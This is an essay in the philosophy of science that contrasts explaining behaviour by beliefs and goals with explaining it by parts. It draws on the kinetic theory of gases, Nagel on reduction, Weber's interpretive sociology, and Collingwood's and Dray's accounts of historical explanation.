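# Empathetic and Reductive Explanation: Understanding Agents by Their Beliefs and Goals or by Their Parts

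## Two ways to explain what something does

Empathetic explanation and reductive explanation are two ways to explain why a person, an animal or a machine behaves as it does. Suppose a man is chopping wood. An empathetic explanation is that he wants firewood and believes the stove is empty. A reductive explanation is that signals travel from his brain down the spinal cord and along the nerves to his shoulders, arms and back, where muscles contract and pull on the bones, bringing the axe down. Both explanations can be true of the same stroke, even though they use almost entirely different terms.

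Philosophers and social scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether these are two kinds of explanation or one. In *Explanation in the Social Sciences*, the philosopher Merrilee Salmon connects this dispute to a larger one about whether the social sciences are sciences at all. History, anthropology and sociology may need their own methods and standards if explaining a person is a different kind of task from explaining a gas. If the task is the same and people are just more complicated, these fields should share the aims of physics but expect less exact results.

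### Explaining by beliefs and goals

An empathetic explanation accounts for behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals, motives or feelings to an agent. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief can be false. A man who believes that his stove is empty will go out and chop wood, even if his wife filled the stove an hour ago. A goal is something the agent tries to bring about, such as a full basket of logs. A motive is what makes the goal worth pursuing to the agent. The man may want the logs because the kitchen is cold, because he promised his mother, or because he sells them by the road. Philosophers often use the word "desire" for both goals and motives.

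Beliefs and goals explain actions together. A man who believes the stove is empty but is leaving for a month has no reason to pick up the axe, and neither does a man who wants a fire but thinks the shed is full of firewood. Uwe Peters describes this as the standard account of action explanation in philosophy and psychology. He gives the example of a woman who arrives late at a station, sees that her train is about to leave, and starts to run. On the standard account, she runs because she wants to catch the train and believes she will miss it if she walks. Psychologists use the word "mentalizing" for attributing mental states to other people in order to understand and deal with them. According to the orthodox view, as *Phenomenology of Social Explanation* describes it, people do this in all sorts of everyday situations, such as driving in traffic.

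### Explaining by parts: the temperature of a gas

A reductive explanation shows how a phenomenon results from units that the explainer already accepts as basic for the purpose. The verb "reduce" comes from the Latin for "bring back", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* adds that whoever reduces one thing to another usually implies that the first is nothing over and above the second. Explanation by mechanisms, which shows how parts and their activities together produce an effect, is closely related. The textbook example of reduction is the temperature of a gas, which sets the standard people have in mind when they ask whether beliefs could also be reduced.

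Experimenters found long ago that for a fixed amount of thin gas the pressure p, the volume V and the absolute temperature T obey a simple law:

pV = CT

where C is a constant for that amount of gas. Nothing in this law mentions molecules. Suppose now that the gas consists of N molecules of mass m, far too small for their size to matter, flying about in a cubical box of side L and bouncing off the walls without losing energy. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v (measured straight towards the wall) bounces back and so transfers momentum 2mv to it. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v. Its average push on the wall is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure. Since the molecules favour no direction, one third of their kinetic energy, on average, belongs to motion towards and away from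 any given pair of walls. With ε for the mean kinetic energy of one molecule, the result is

pV = (2/3)Nε

The two equations have the same left-hand side. The gas law therefore follows from mechanics if the mean kinetic energy of the molecules is proportional to the temperature, and the measured value of C fixes the proportion:

ε = (3/2)kT

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm day, ε comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that much energy moves at roughly 500 metres a second. Twenty-five litres of air at ordinary pressure hold about 6 × 10²³ molecules, whose energies of motion add up to some 3,700 joules. If someone heats the same air to 600 kelvin in a closed container, the mean energy doubles and so does the pressure, which is why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

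Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), used this derivation to state two formal conditions for reduction. The first, connectability, requires a statement that links the vocabularies of the two theories. The word "temperature" does not occur in the assumptions of mechanics, and, trivial exceptions aside, a valid argument cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. Here the linking statement, which later writers call a bridge law, is the equation between ε and T. The second condition, derivability, requires that the laws of the science being reduced follow logically from the more basic theory together with the links.

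He thought the link could be either a convention or a hypothesis, but not a statement of what "temperature" means. People who say that the milk is at ten degrees are mostly not talking about molecules, and many have never heard of them. A physicist may adopt the link as a convention, to connect the theory to thermometer readings. Or she may work out the energy of the molecules indirectly, from how the gas flows or conducts heat, and then check whether it rises in step with the temperature. In that case the link is a hypothesis, which could have turned out false.

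Meeting the two conditions alone is also too easy, since anyone can invent premises from which a known law follows. Nagel therefore asked for independent evidence and new results as well, and the kinetic theory has both. If we drop the assumption that molecules have no size and do not attract one another, the same reasoning yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better than the simple law does. Physicists have also calculated the number of molecules in a given volume from heat measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a liquid and from the structure of crystals, and the values agree well.

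Some philosophers dispute even this example, which is cleaner than most. Paul Needham argues that gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy once one states the more basic theory in full. Strict derivation also fails in other well-known examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the case of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which makes the acceleration near the ground constant. In Newton's theory, the acceleration grows slightly as the body nears the centre of the earth, so the theory yields only an approximation to Galileo's law and strictly contradicts it. Nagel later accepted approximations of this kind. His account still describes what reducers aim at, but because even physics sometimes achieves only approximate derivations, we should not require strict ones in psychology.

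The physiologist's story explains the movement of the woodcutter's axe, but it does not meet Nagel's conditions for reducing the neighbour's explanation. To meet them, it would have to link "he believes that the stove is empty" to a state of the woodcutter's nerve cells, and derive the rule that people who want a fire and believe the stove is empty tend to fetch wood. Without both, it is only a second explanation alongside the neighbour's.

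A successful reduction would not make the neighbour wrong either. Nagel gives the example of headaches. If physiologists one day state the exact physical and chemical conditions under which headaches occur, they will have explained headaches, but the headaches will still be real. Salmon makes the same point about gases. An explanation in terms of pressure and temperature can stay correct and informative after someone has given a deeper one in terms of molecules.

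### What counts as basic

A physiologist explaining the axe stroke may stop at cells, taking it as given that a muscle fibre shortens when a nerve signal reaches it. A biochemist who wants to know why the fibre shortens explains it by the protein molecules sliding past one another inside it, and takes the behaviour of molecules as given. Neither is wrong to stop where they do, because they are answering different questions.

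Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, arranged the sciences on this principle. They listed six levels (social groups, many-celled living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles), so that things at one level have parts at the level below. They hoped scientists would reduce each level to the next one down. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could explain even the simplest regularity of psychology directly by subatomic physics. But they thought psychological laws might be explained by the behavior of nerve cells, nerve cells by biochemistry, and molecules by atomic physics. These steps can be combined, because if one science reduces to a second and the second to a third, the first also reduces to the third. They offered this as a working hypothesis that evidence might still refute.

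What counts as basic also changes over time. Nagel pointed out that the science of heat reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. So the question of whether psychology can be reduced is incomplete until we specify which science it would be reduced to, and as of what date.

Social groups are at the top of the list of levels, and their parts are people. Suppose an economist explains a rise in the price of firewood by what thousands of households believe about the coming winter and how warm they want to be. Her explanation is reductive about the price, because it explains a social phenomenon by its parts, and empathetic about the households, because it uses their beliefs and goals. An explanation can be reductive even if the things it reduces to aren't physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Bishop Berkeley,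 who held that tables and chairs are collections of ideas, among the reductionists. The contrast between the two kinds of explanation therefore has to be drawn for one thing at a time. It is sharp for the woodcutter, whose parts are cells, but it disappears for the market because the market's parts are people with beliefs and goals.

### What "empathetic" can mean

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Psychologists have since used it for such different things that one definition from 1969 would include envy and joy at another's misfortune. Three of its uses matter for explanation.

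Someone may cite another person's mental states without taking that person's perspective or sharing his feelings. The neighbour can know that the man wants firewood because the man told him, or because the man has chopped wood every Saturday for years. The neighbour may instead work out what the man wants by perspective-taking, which means imagining himself in the man's place. He pictures a cold kitchen and an empty stove, and asks himself what he would do. Or he may share the man's feeling and feel cold himself.

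These can occur separately. A doctor who reads in a file that a patient has depression can infer that the patient is sad without imagining anything or feeling sad herself. A swindler may be very good at imagining how a deal looks to his victim without sharing any of the victim's hopes. A newborn baby who hears another baby cry will often start to cry too, which psychologists call emotional contagion. The baby picks up the feeling but does not explain it or attribute it to anyone, since it does not yet properly distinguish itself from others. Unlike contagion, sympathy is concern for someone in trouble, and a person can have it without feeling anything like what the sufferer feels.

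For the comparison with reduction, an explanation is empathetic if it cites the agent's beliefs, goals, motives or feelings, however the explainer learned of them. This definition leaves open whether perspective-taking is the best or only way to learn of them, a question to settle by argument and experiment. The explainer need not share the agent's feelings. A historian who feels only disgust at a massacre can still explain it by what its planners believed and wanted.

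Philosophers seldom use "empathetic" and "reductive" as a pair. They mostly write of understanding, reason explanation (explaining an action by the considerations the person acted on) or intentional explanation. The closest parallels come from sociology. An editor's introduction to Max Weber's *Methodological Foundations of Sociology* (1921) describes his approach as an empathetic understanding of the meanings people bring to their interactions. *Verstehen for Sociology* (Turco and Zuckerman 2017) discusses the sociologist Duncan Watts's distinction between two modes of inquiry. One seeks an empathetic link between the reader of an account and the people in it. The other, called "causal", looks for general mechanisms that yield testable predictions. The term "reductive" leaves open whether citing a person's reasons is already citing causes, while the contrast between "empathetic" and "causal"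 assumes that it is not, which is disputed.

### Three places where the two might differ

The two explanations might differ, first, in what they cite. The neighbour cites a belief and a goal, while the physiologist cites nerves and muscles. If beliefs turn out to be states of nerve cells, as temperature turned out to be a matter of molecular motion, the two are describing the same things in different words. If there is no such link, either beliefs are something more that an account of the cells leaves out, or the neighbour is citing things that do not exist.

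Or the difference might lie in how people reach the explanations. The physiologist can put electrodes on the man's arm. The neighbour watches, asks, and perhaps imagines himself at the cold stove, which nobody can do with a gas. Such imagining might give knowledge that measurement never could, or it might just be a shortcut to conclusions that need checking like any others.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the two kinds of explanation differ in what makes them correct. Suppose the man wants firewood and believes the stove is empty, but is chopping only because his brother bet him that he could not split the big log. The neighbour has cited a real belief and a real goal that make sense of the chopping, but his explanation is wrong. Some philosophers say it is wrong because the belief and the goal did not cause the chopping, just as the physiologist would reject an explanation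 that cited a nerve signal that did not cause the movement. Others reply that it is wrong because the man did not act in light of those considerations, and that this is not a claim about causes.

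## Weber: understanding states of mind as the mark of social science

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German lawyer and political economist who helped found sociology, held that social scientists can understand why the things they study behave as they do, and that natural scientists never can. He gave this view its final form in the first chapter of *Economy and Society*, which is part of the English volume *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*.

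German scholars of Weber's time disagreed over method. Some economists wanted general laws like those of mechanics. Many historians, in a tradition going back to Johann Gustav Droysen and Wilhelm Dilthey, held that human affairs call for understanding instead, and that each sequence of events is unique. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to the English volume, describes Weber as taking something from both camps. Weber agreed that a historian must see an action from the point of view of the person acting, but he insisted that any causal claim requires general concepts, in history as much as in chemistry.

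### Understanding in order to explain

Weber defines sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to understand it, and through this explains its course and effects causally. The German text, which Reclam reprints as *Soziologische Grundbegriffe* (2019), links the two parts of the definition with the word *dadurch*, "through this". Weber thus treats understanding as a step towards causal explanation rather than an alternative to it.

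Weber defines action as behaviour to which a person attaches a meaning, including deliberately doing nothing. The meaning is whatever the person has in mind, whether or not it is correct. A sociologist studying a contract asks only what the people who signed it took it to mean, while a judge may ask what it really means. Action is social if it takes account of what others do. An accidental collision between two cyclists is like a natural event, but they are acting socially if they swerve to avoid each other or trade insults afterwards. Weber saw no sharp boundary between action and mere reaction. Much of what people do from habit is close to mere reaction, and most of the time people are only vaguely aware of what they mean by their actions.

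Weber distinguishes two ways to understand an action. In direct understanding, an observer can tell by seeing or hearing that someone is chopping wood, is aiming a gun or is angry. Explanatory understanding adds the motive. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, laying in firewood for himself, chopping for recreation or working off a fit of rage, which Weber counts as an irrational motive. The man with the gun may be acting on orders in a firing squad, fighting an enemy or taking revenge. Giving the motive places the act in a larger context where it makes sense, and Weber regards this as explaining the act. But an observer who sees only the axe coming down cannot tell which of the four motives the woodcutter has, so he needs other evidence.

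Some motives are also easier to understand than others. We most easily understand someone who chooses suitable means to a goal, given facts that we know too. We can also follow mistakes that we might make ourselves, and feelings such as envy or pride, even when the other person feels them more strongly than we could. Ultimate values are harder to understand, and Weber mentions extreme religious devotion and fanatical belief in the rights of man as examples that people who do not share them may fail to grasp. The observer may then have to accept the value as a given and understand only what follows from it. An atheist may not see why a hermit thinks that comfort endangers his soul, but can easily understand that he sleeps on stone because he believes this.

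### Two tests for an interpretation

An interpretation can make sense and still be false, so Weber distinguished two tests. An interpretation has adequacy of meaning if its parts fit together in a way that we recognise as typical, judging by our usual habits of thought and feeling. It has causal adequacy if experience shows that people probably do behave that way. In Weber's example of a sum, the correct solution has adequacy of meaning because it follows the rules of arithmetic that we accept. Causal adequacy concerns how likely people are to reach that solution, or a particular wrong one. If nine out of ten children forget to carry the one, a teacher's assumption that they followed the rules makes sense but does not fit what they wrote.

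The physiologist Johannes von Kries introduced the idea of an adequate cause, one that makes its effect probable without making it certain. Neumann's essay *Kausalität, Wahrscheinlichkeit und Verstehen* is about von Kries's influence on Weber. Weber thought that one could always estimate the probability in some way, but could rarely put a number on it.

The two tests allow four combinations, and Weber gives examples of three. He gives no example of an interpretation that fails both tests, but it is easy to make one up.

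| | Experience shows that it is probable | Experience does not show that it is probable |
|---|---|---|
| It makes sense to us | Gresham's law: people spend the coins with less silver and keep the others | Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia shaped Western culture |
| It does not make sense to us as action | Death rates, rainfall | A man chops wood because his neighbour's name has seven letters |

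Gresham's law, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor later used in an argument against reduction, describes what happens when two coins have the same legal value but one contains more precious metal. Suppose two silver coins each count as one shilling, but the old one contains twelve pence worth of silver and the new one only nine. Someone who owes 100 shillings can pay with old coins containing 1,200 pence worth of silver or new coins containing 900. He pays with the new coins and hoards, melts or exports the old ones. Other people reason the same way, so the old coins disappear from circulation.

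This interpretation makes sense of the disappearance, but Weber points out that only experience, ultimately statistics on the coins in circulation, can show how far people really behave this way. He thought the evidence supported the law very well, although he quotes no figures. Observers had noticed the coins disappearing before anyone worked out the interpretation. He says we need the interpretation to have a satisfying causal explanation, but the law would be worthless for understanding what people really do if there were no evidence for it.

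The historian Eduard Meyer argued that the battles of Marathon, Salamis and Plataea were decisive for the character of Greek culture, and so of Western culture. Part of his evidence was how the Greek oracles and prophets had behaved towards the Persians, which suggested that a Persian victory would have strengthened religious authorities. Weber found the theory ingenious and very plausible. Since history can't be rerun with a Persian victory, the best available check, though an imperfect one, is how the Persians behaved in places where they did win, such as Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor. Weber admitted that the theory's plausibility had to make up for some of the missing evidence, and that many historical explanations can't be checked even this well.

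By contrast, an actuary can predict quite accurately how many seventy-year-olds will die within a year, but there is usually no motive to understand, because people do not usually die for a reason of their own. Weber put mortality statistics in the same class as statistics of rainfall and fatigue. But what people do because they know they will die, such as making a will, is meaningful action.

These two tests apply to types of action, and an interpretation can pass both and still be wrong about a particular man, such as a woodcutter who is chopping only to win a bet. For a single action, Weber requires the interpreter to identify both the outward act and the motive correctly, and to understand how they are connected. To check this, he recommends comparing as many cases as possible that are alike except for the motive in question. For example, one could watch what the woodcutter does on days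 when nobody has made a bet with him. Psychological experiments can make such comparisons more accurately, but only for a few kinds of behaviour. Where there are no comparable cases, the historian can only imagine the motive absent and work out what would probably have happened, a procedure Weber called uncertain.

### Measuring departures from a rational course

Gresham's law describes people who care only about their money and never make mistakes, and few people are like that. Weber called such a construction an ideal type, without meaning "ideal" as praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* explains that one forms an ideal type by exaggerating some aspects of a phenomenon into a coherent picture that nobody will find in pure form. Weber compares this to the way a physicist calculates how a reaction would go in a perfect vacuum.

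Weber used ideal types mainly to measure what they leave out. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, he would first work out how people would have traded if they had not been carried away by emotion, and then use emotion to explain the difference. Suppose a bank failure makes a company less profitable, so that calm investors would value its shares at 90 marks instead of 100, but the price falls to 60. Investors' sensible efforts to avoid losses explain the first 10 marks of the fall, and fear, rumour and error have to explain the other 30. For the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, Weber similarly recommends that a historian work out what the two commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would each have done with full knowledge of both sides' situations. Where their actual decisions differed, the historian can look for misinformation, mistakes in strategy or reasoning, temperament, or concerns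 that had nothing to do with strategy.

The result depends on the baseline. An investor who expects others to panic has a good reason to sell first, so calm people may have caused some of the 30 marks. It is hard to say how people would have traded without fear, because a rational investor has to consider other people's fear. For political and military cases, the German text of *Soziologische Grundbegriffe* requires the imagined rational actor to know the intentions of everyone else involved. If we apply the same rule to the stock exchange, much of the panic could be rational.

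Parsons worried instead that this method leads Weber to divide everything into the rational and the irrational. Weber's category of emotional action, for example, mixes inherited emotional tendencies with values that people hold but have never clearly formulated. Weber knew that readers might think he was overestimating human reason, and he replied that he used rational action only as a convenient measure, without claiming anything about how rational people really are. He also admitted that scholars often give rationalistic interpretations where they do not belong.

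### People and cells

A physiologist can treat a person as a collection of cells, and Weber had no doubt that this yields valuable causal knowledge. The physiologist observes the cells, finds regularities and uses them to explain particular events. But we do not "understand" the cells, because they do not act for reasons we could grasp. A sociologist studying a state or a company can also find regularities, and can then understand why the individuals in it act as they do. Weber held that this understanding distinguishes sociological knowledge and that the natural sciences can never achieve it.

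Weber added that understanding states of mind has a drawback, because results based on interpretation are more hypothetical and fragmentary than results based on observation alone. The difficulty is in identifying motives, which a physiologist studying a muscle fibre doesn't have to do. People may hide their real motives even from themselves, so even an honest report of one's own reasons has limited value. Two acts that look the same may have opposite meanings. A person may also be torn between two motives that we understand perfectly well, and often we can tell which was stronger only from what he does in the end.

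Weber held that sociologists must take account of facts that have no meaning in his sense. Fatigue, memory and the need for food affect what people do, as does a flood that drives them from their land. He thought researchers might also discover regularities of this kind behind conduct that seems full of meaning, for example in people's biological inheritance, though he had seen little sign of this so far. Such discoveries would give sociologists more facts to take into account but would not change their task.

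This protects Weber's view from most of what physiologists might find, since he can treat almost any finding as another circumstance in which people act. But if researchers showed that people's motives make no difference to what they do, interpretations in terms of motives would lack causal adequacy, and by Weber's own standard they would be useless as explanations.

### Understanding Caesar without being Caesar

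Textbooks often turn this view into advice to put oneself in other people's place. Simply Psychology, a teaching website, describes *Verstehen* (German for "understanding") as a way to "walk in someone else's shoes" and contrasts it with methods that stress objectivity and statistics. The methods textbook chapter *Historical Roots of Qualitative Research* presents *Verstehen* as a source of qualitative research, which relies more on interviews and observation than on numbers. It names Weber among those who brought *Verstehen* into sociology.

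Weber repeats the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". Imagining oneself in the place of the person one is studying helps a great deal, he says, but is not essential. According to the German text, *Soziologische Grundbegriffe*, being able to relive an experience fully is important for the *Evidenz* of understanding, which means how immediately clear it is to us. The English translation obscures this by rendering *Evidenz* as "verifiable accuracy", which wrongly suggests that imagination can verify an interpretation. A few pages later, Weber says that an interpretation, however clear, is in itself only a causal hypothesis (the translation omits "causal") and has to be checked against what happens.

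The contrast with statistics is also mistaken. Weber wanted statistical evidence for Gresham's law, and he counted figures on crime, prices and occupations as sociological statistics because they record what people do for reasons. Neumann calls it a strong simplification to trace statistical research back to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim and interpretive research to Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that Weber based understanding on non-cognitive empathy.

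The popular version has some basis, since Weber does say that an action can become clear to us either through the intellect or through sharing the feelings of the person who acts. But neither kind of clarity shows that the interpretation is true. The philosopher Carl Hempel later objected that empathy can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish them, a point Weber had already largely accepted.

### States and companies as the acts of individuals

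Although Weber refused to reduce people to cells, he did reduce states and companies to the people in them. A lawyer may treat a company as a person who owns things and owes money, but Weber says that in sociology there is no collective personality that acts. If a newspaper reports that Prussia has gone to war, the sociologist has to ask what reasons the ministers had for deciding to fight, the clerks for passing on the orders and the soldiers for obeying them.

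The economist Joseph Schumpeter named this position methodological individualism. Daniel Little, in *Methodological individualism* (2008), notes that it is often a form of reductionism, and compares it to the view that mental states must be reducible to facts about the nervous system. But unlike the parts of a nervous system, Weber's basic units, such as the households behind the price of firewood, have beliefs and goals.

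The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* says that social science explanations stop at individuals because they aim at understanding. We can understand actions because a person's mental states motivate them, and only individuals have such states. In the entry's example, apologising after a cough is an action, while the cough itself is only behaviour. Without the aim of understanding, the reason for stopping at individuals disappears. The philosopher Karl Popper kept the individualism but denied that understanding plays a special role in the social sciences. But if social scientists are only looking for causes, it is not clear why they should prefer an explanation by individual actions to a reliable link between, say, inflation and unemployment.

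Individual actions, and the goals behind them, can explain results that nobody intended. The same entry describes an example by the economist Friedrich von Hayek, in which a path forms through a wood. The first walker picks the easiest way through and tramples the undergrowth slightly, which makes that way a little easier for the next walker, who does the same. Each of them only wants to get through the wood, but together they make a path.

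Weber explains society through individuals who themselves depend on it, since they have ideas about the state and act on them. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, instead asked his readers to think of men as if they had sprung up from the earth like mushrooms, with no ties to one another. In Weber's account, a taxpayer sends in his money because he believes the state has a right to it, and the state exists partly because enough people believe this. Bulle and Di Iorio, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, therefore accept that an individualist may mention social institutions in an explanation. But this makes the reduction looser than that of heat to the motion of molecules, because a physicist can describe that motion without using the word "temperature", while nobody can describe what the taxpayer believes without using the word "state" or something like it.

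Some sociologists of Weber's time started from society as a whole and asked what each group contributes to its survival, as a physiologist asks what an organ does for the body. In *Soziologische Grundbegriffe*, Weber recalls a physiologist who knew where the spleen was and how big it was, but told his students that nothing was known about it because he did not know its function. Weber thought that questions about function were indispensable for finding out which actions matter, but that they could not replace the question of what leads people to act in those ways. He would have asked that question about a socialist economy too, because a method that starts from individuals does not imply approval of individualism.

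Unlike Weber, Durkheim wanted to explain social facts by earlier social facts and not by states of individual minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*. Miller, in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation* (online 2022), objects that Weber's approach allows only people's reasons as ultimate explanations, and so excludes some hypotheses about the influence of objective interests before anyone has tested them. Suppose a tariff survives for decades because it benefits landowners, although no landowner or official ever supports it for that reason. Weber could accept that the interest and the tariff go together, but he would consider the explanation unfinished until somebody found the motives that connect them. Miller's objection is good if Weber's rule is meant to tell all social scientists what they may look for.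 It is weaker against Weber himself, who said he did not want to impose his definition of sociology on anyone.

### Animals and machines

Weber left open how far we can understand animals. He noticed that many animals respond to commands, anger and affection in ways that do not seem purely mechanical, and he thought a sociology of people and their domestic animals was possible in theory. But we have no reliable way to find out what an animal has in mind. He also doubted that we are much better at sharing the feelings of people in what he called primitive societies.

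Weber thought biologists studying termites had to be content, for the time being, with describing what the queens, workers and soldiers each do for the colony. They also wanted to know what makes an individual termite develop into a soldier and behave like one. What progress they had made came from finding chemical stimuli, or effects of nutrition and parasites, in the individual insect. So when researchers could not find out an animal's motives, if it had any, they looked for explanations in its parts.

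Machines can be understood, but only through the purposes of the people who make and use them. Someone who digs up an old toothed wheel can measure it and work out how it turned, but according to Weber she won't understand it until she learns what people wanted it for, perhaps to drive a clock that told monks when to pray. Weber looks for these goals in the monks and the clockmaker, not in the clock. He also lists the output of machines, along with rainfall, among the things whose statistics have no meaning. Whether we can understand something in this sense therefore doesn't depend on whether it is alive. We can understand a clock because somebody made it for a purpose, but we can't understand the living cells in the clockmaker's hand this way.

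### Method, subject matter or interest

Philosophers in Weber's day disagreed about what separates the study of culture from the study of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hermann Cohen thought scholars form concepts in the same way in both and only the subject matter differs. Wilhelm Windelband thought the aim and method differ too, because natural scientists look for laws and historians look for what is distinctive about a particular case. Weber's sociology does not fit Windelband's division, since its practitioners look for general rules about action and leave particular events to historians.

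Weber held, as Parsons reports, that causal proof has the same logic in every science. The researcher describes the case in selected terms, brings it under general concepts, and compares it with real or imagined cases in which the facts were different. But Weber adds a requirement for sociology that does not apply to chemistry. He calls a regularity a sociological generalisation only if it makes sense in terms of somebody's motives.

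Much of what Weber writes suggests that this requirement merely reflects what sociologists want to know. He says that one may treat a person as a collection of cells "for other cognitive purposes", and that facts without meaning are no less important than those with it. If the requirement reflected nothing more, social and natural science would differ only in the interests of those who practise them, and a criminologist who just wanted to predict next year's burglaries could ignore the requirement.

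But interest alone cannot explain why the natural sciences could never achieve the same thing. However curious a biologist is about what a muscle cell is trying to do, the cell has no motive for her to find, while the woodcutter has one. So the difference also depends on the subject matter, even though the woodcutter is made of cells and the biologist and the sociologist may be studying the same stroke of the axe.

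Weber says that the more exactly psychologists describe the elements of mental life in the manner of natural science, the less we can understand them. Even if this is true, a physiologist might still show that wanting firewood is a particular state of nerve cells. A list of the cells involved would not tell us why the man is chopping wood, but a list of molecular speeds does not look like a temperature either, even though a gas's temperature depends on them. Weber gives a reason to think that someone who wants to understand the man would still need the explanation by motives, but he gives no argument that motives cannot be reduced to states of nerve cells.

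One could also ask whether understanding adds knowledge or only the satisfaction of finding something familiar. Weber defines adequacy of meaning by our own habits of thought and feeling, so two observers with different habits could disagree about it while agreeing on all the facts. But the interpretation of Gresham's law does add knowledge, because we can infer from it that the old coins should stay in circulation if people cannot tell them from the new ones, or if shopkeepers are free to accept them at a higher value. Someone who had only observed that the old coins tend to disappear would not know this. Understanding people's motives can therefore help us predict when a regularity will break down, but so can explanations by parts. Physicists can use the kinetic theory, for example, to predict when the simple gas law will fail.

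## The case that explaining persons is different in kind

Weber treated understanding as a step towards causal explanation. The historian Johann Gustav Droysen (1808–1884) and the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) had contrasted the two, and several twentieth-century philosophers tried to support this contrast with arguments. They held that explaining an action is a different task from explaining a landslide, and would remain so even if people were as predictable as the tides.

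Droysen wrote that historical research seeks to understand, not to explain, and by explaining he meant deriving something by inference. Dilthey wrote, in a line the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". He thought that in nature we only observe one thing following another and need a hypothesis about what connects them, while in our own minds we experience the connection itself. A man who gets angry at an insult experiences the insult as making him angry, so he doesn't have to look for a law that links the two.

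Even if Dilthey is right about this, it applies only to one's own mind. A historian does not experience a dead king's anger, and has only his letters and what others wrote about him. Imagining oneself in the king's place is therefore not enough, and neither Droysen nor Dilthey thought it was. Droysen wanted historians to check whether their sources were reliable, learn how people used words at the time, and piece together the course of events, since nobody observes the whole of a rebellion. In his later work, Dilthey stressed that we understand people through lasting expressions such as laws, buildings and books, whose meaning depends on shared customs. A visitor who sees rows of chairs facing a lectern knows that people come there to listen, without imagining what anyone in particular feels.

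### Collingwood: thinking the thought again

The English philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) argued in *The Idea of History* (1946) that an action has an inside, the thought it expresses, while an event has none. In *The Leopard Does Not Change Its Spots*, Ahlskog and D'Oro show that the same movements can be different actions, using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man working a pump handle, who may be filling a house's water tank or poisoning the people who live there. According to Collingwood, a historian who has discovered the thought behind an action already understands the action, and a general law would add nothing.

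Collingwood called the historian's method re-enactment. A historian reading a Roman emperor's edict first has to see the situation as the emperor saw it. Then she works out, as if the problem were her own, what he could have done and the reasons for each option. In doing so, she goes through the reasoning that led him to issue the edict and judges whether it supports what he did.

All this assumes that two people can think the same thought, even centuries apart. Collingwood's model was geometry, where a student who works through Euclid's proof that two angles of a triangle are equal thinks what Euclid thought, although she cannot share his sensations. To follow the proof, she must judge whether each step supports the next. D'Oro (2009) explains in *The Autonomy of the Human Sciences* that Collingwood therefore compared the study of mind to logic and moral philosophy, which judge thinking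 by standards. Chemists have no such standards to apply to molecules, because molecules do not reason.

On Collingwood's view, as Rogerson (1990) summarises it, the historian infers past thoughts from evidence, in answer to a question. Critics thought he was crediting historians with telepathy, and the philosopher Patrick Gardiner wrote mockingly of psychological X-ray photographs. Ahlskog and D'Oro say that Collingwood's "inside" was only a metaphor, and that he was distinguishing two kinds of explanation, not claiming special access to other minds. D'Oro also denies that re-enactment is a form of empathy. The historian need not feel the emperor's fear of his generals, but she must see why a man who believed they were plotting would issue such an edict.

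### Dray: why Louis XIV let William go

The Canadian philosopher William Dray gave this idea a more exact form in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). He was arguing against what he called the covering-law model, the view that we explain an event only by bringing it under a general law. One of his examples is a decision by Louis XIV of France.

In the summer of 1688, the Dutch leader William of Orange was preparing to invade England, where James II was king. Louis could have kept him at home by threatening Holland, but he withdrew the military pressure. William landed in November, James fled, and England soon joined the war against France. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it by reconstructing what Louis had in mind:

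- He wanted to conquer Europe, and meant to strike at the Emperor Leopold in Germany.
- For twenty years he had wanted to keep England too busy with its own quarrels to interfere.
- He believed that a landing by William would start a long civil war there.
- While the Dutch were fighting in England, they would be out of his way.

Given all this, the thing to do was to let William go. Louis was wrong about the civil war, because the new regime in England proved unexpectedly stable. But his mistaken belief is still part of the explanation, since withdrawing made sense only if the landing would lead to long troubles.

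Dray calls this a rational explanation. It aims to show that the act was "the thing to have done for the reasons given", not merely what people usually do in such cases, so it contains an element of appraisal. The historian doesn't have to think that Louis was right, but she has to see that his reasons would have been good if the situation had been as he pictured it. Copying out the reasons he gave is not enough. If Louis had written that he withdrew his troops because his doctor had put him on a new diet, we would know what he said and still not understand the decision. O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, similarly argues that readers gain one kind of understanding of people's actions only by evaluating those people's reasons.

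Louis need not have gone through these steps in his head. People often see at once what to do. In such cases Dray means the calculation they would have made if they had had more time, or if someone had later asked them to account for the act. He admits that constructing this calculation afterwards has dangers. An obvious one is that a clever historian can find good reasons for almost anything.

Evidence protects against this. In the simplest case, the historian would have done the same herself and needs no further information. Otherwise she has to add whatever was different about the agent, such as unusual circumstances, a false belief, a purpose she does not share or a principle she finds odd. She stops when the act and the calculation match, which Dray calls a logical equilibrium. To see the problem as the British politician Benjamin Disraeli saw it, she reads his letters, dispatches and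 speeches. New evidence can undo the match at any time. Trevelyan's explanation would fail if someone found a letter in which Louis predicted that William would take England quickly and without a civil war.

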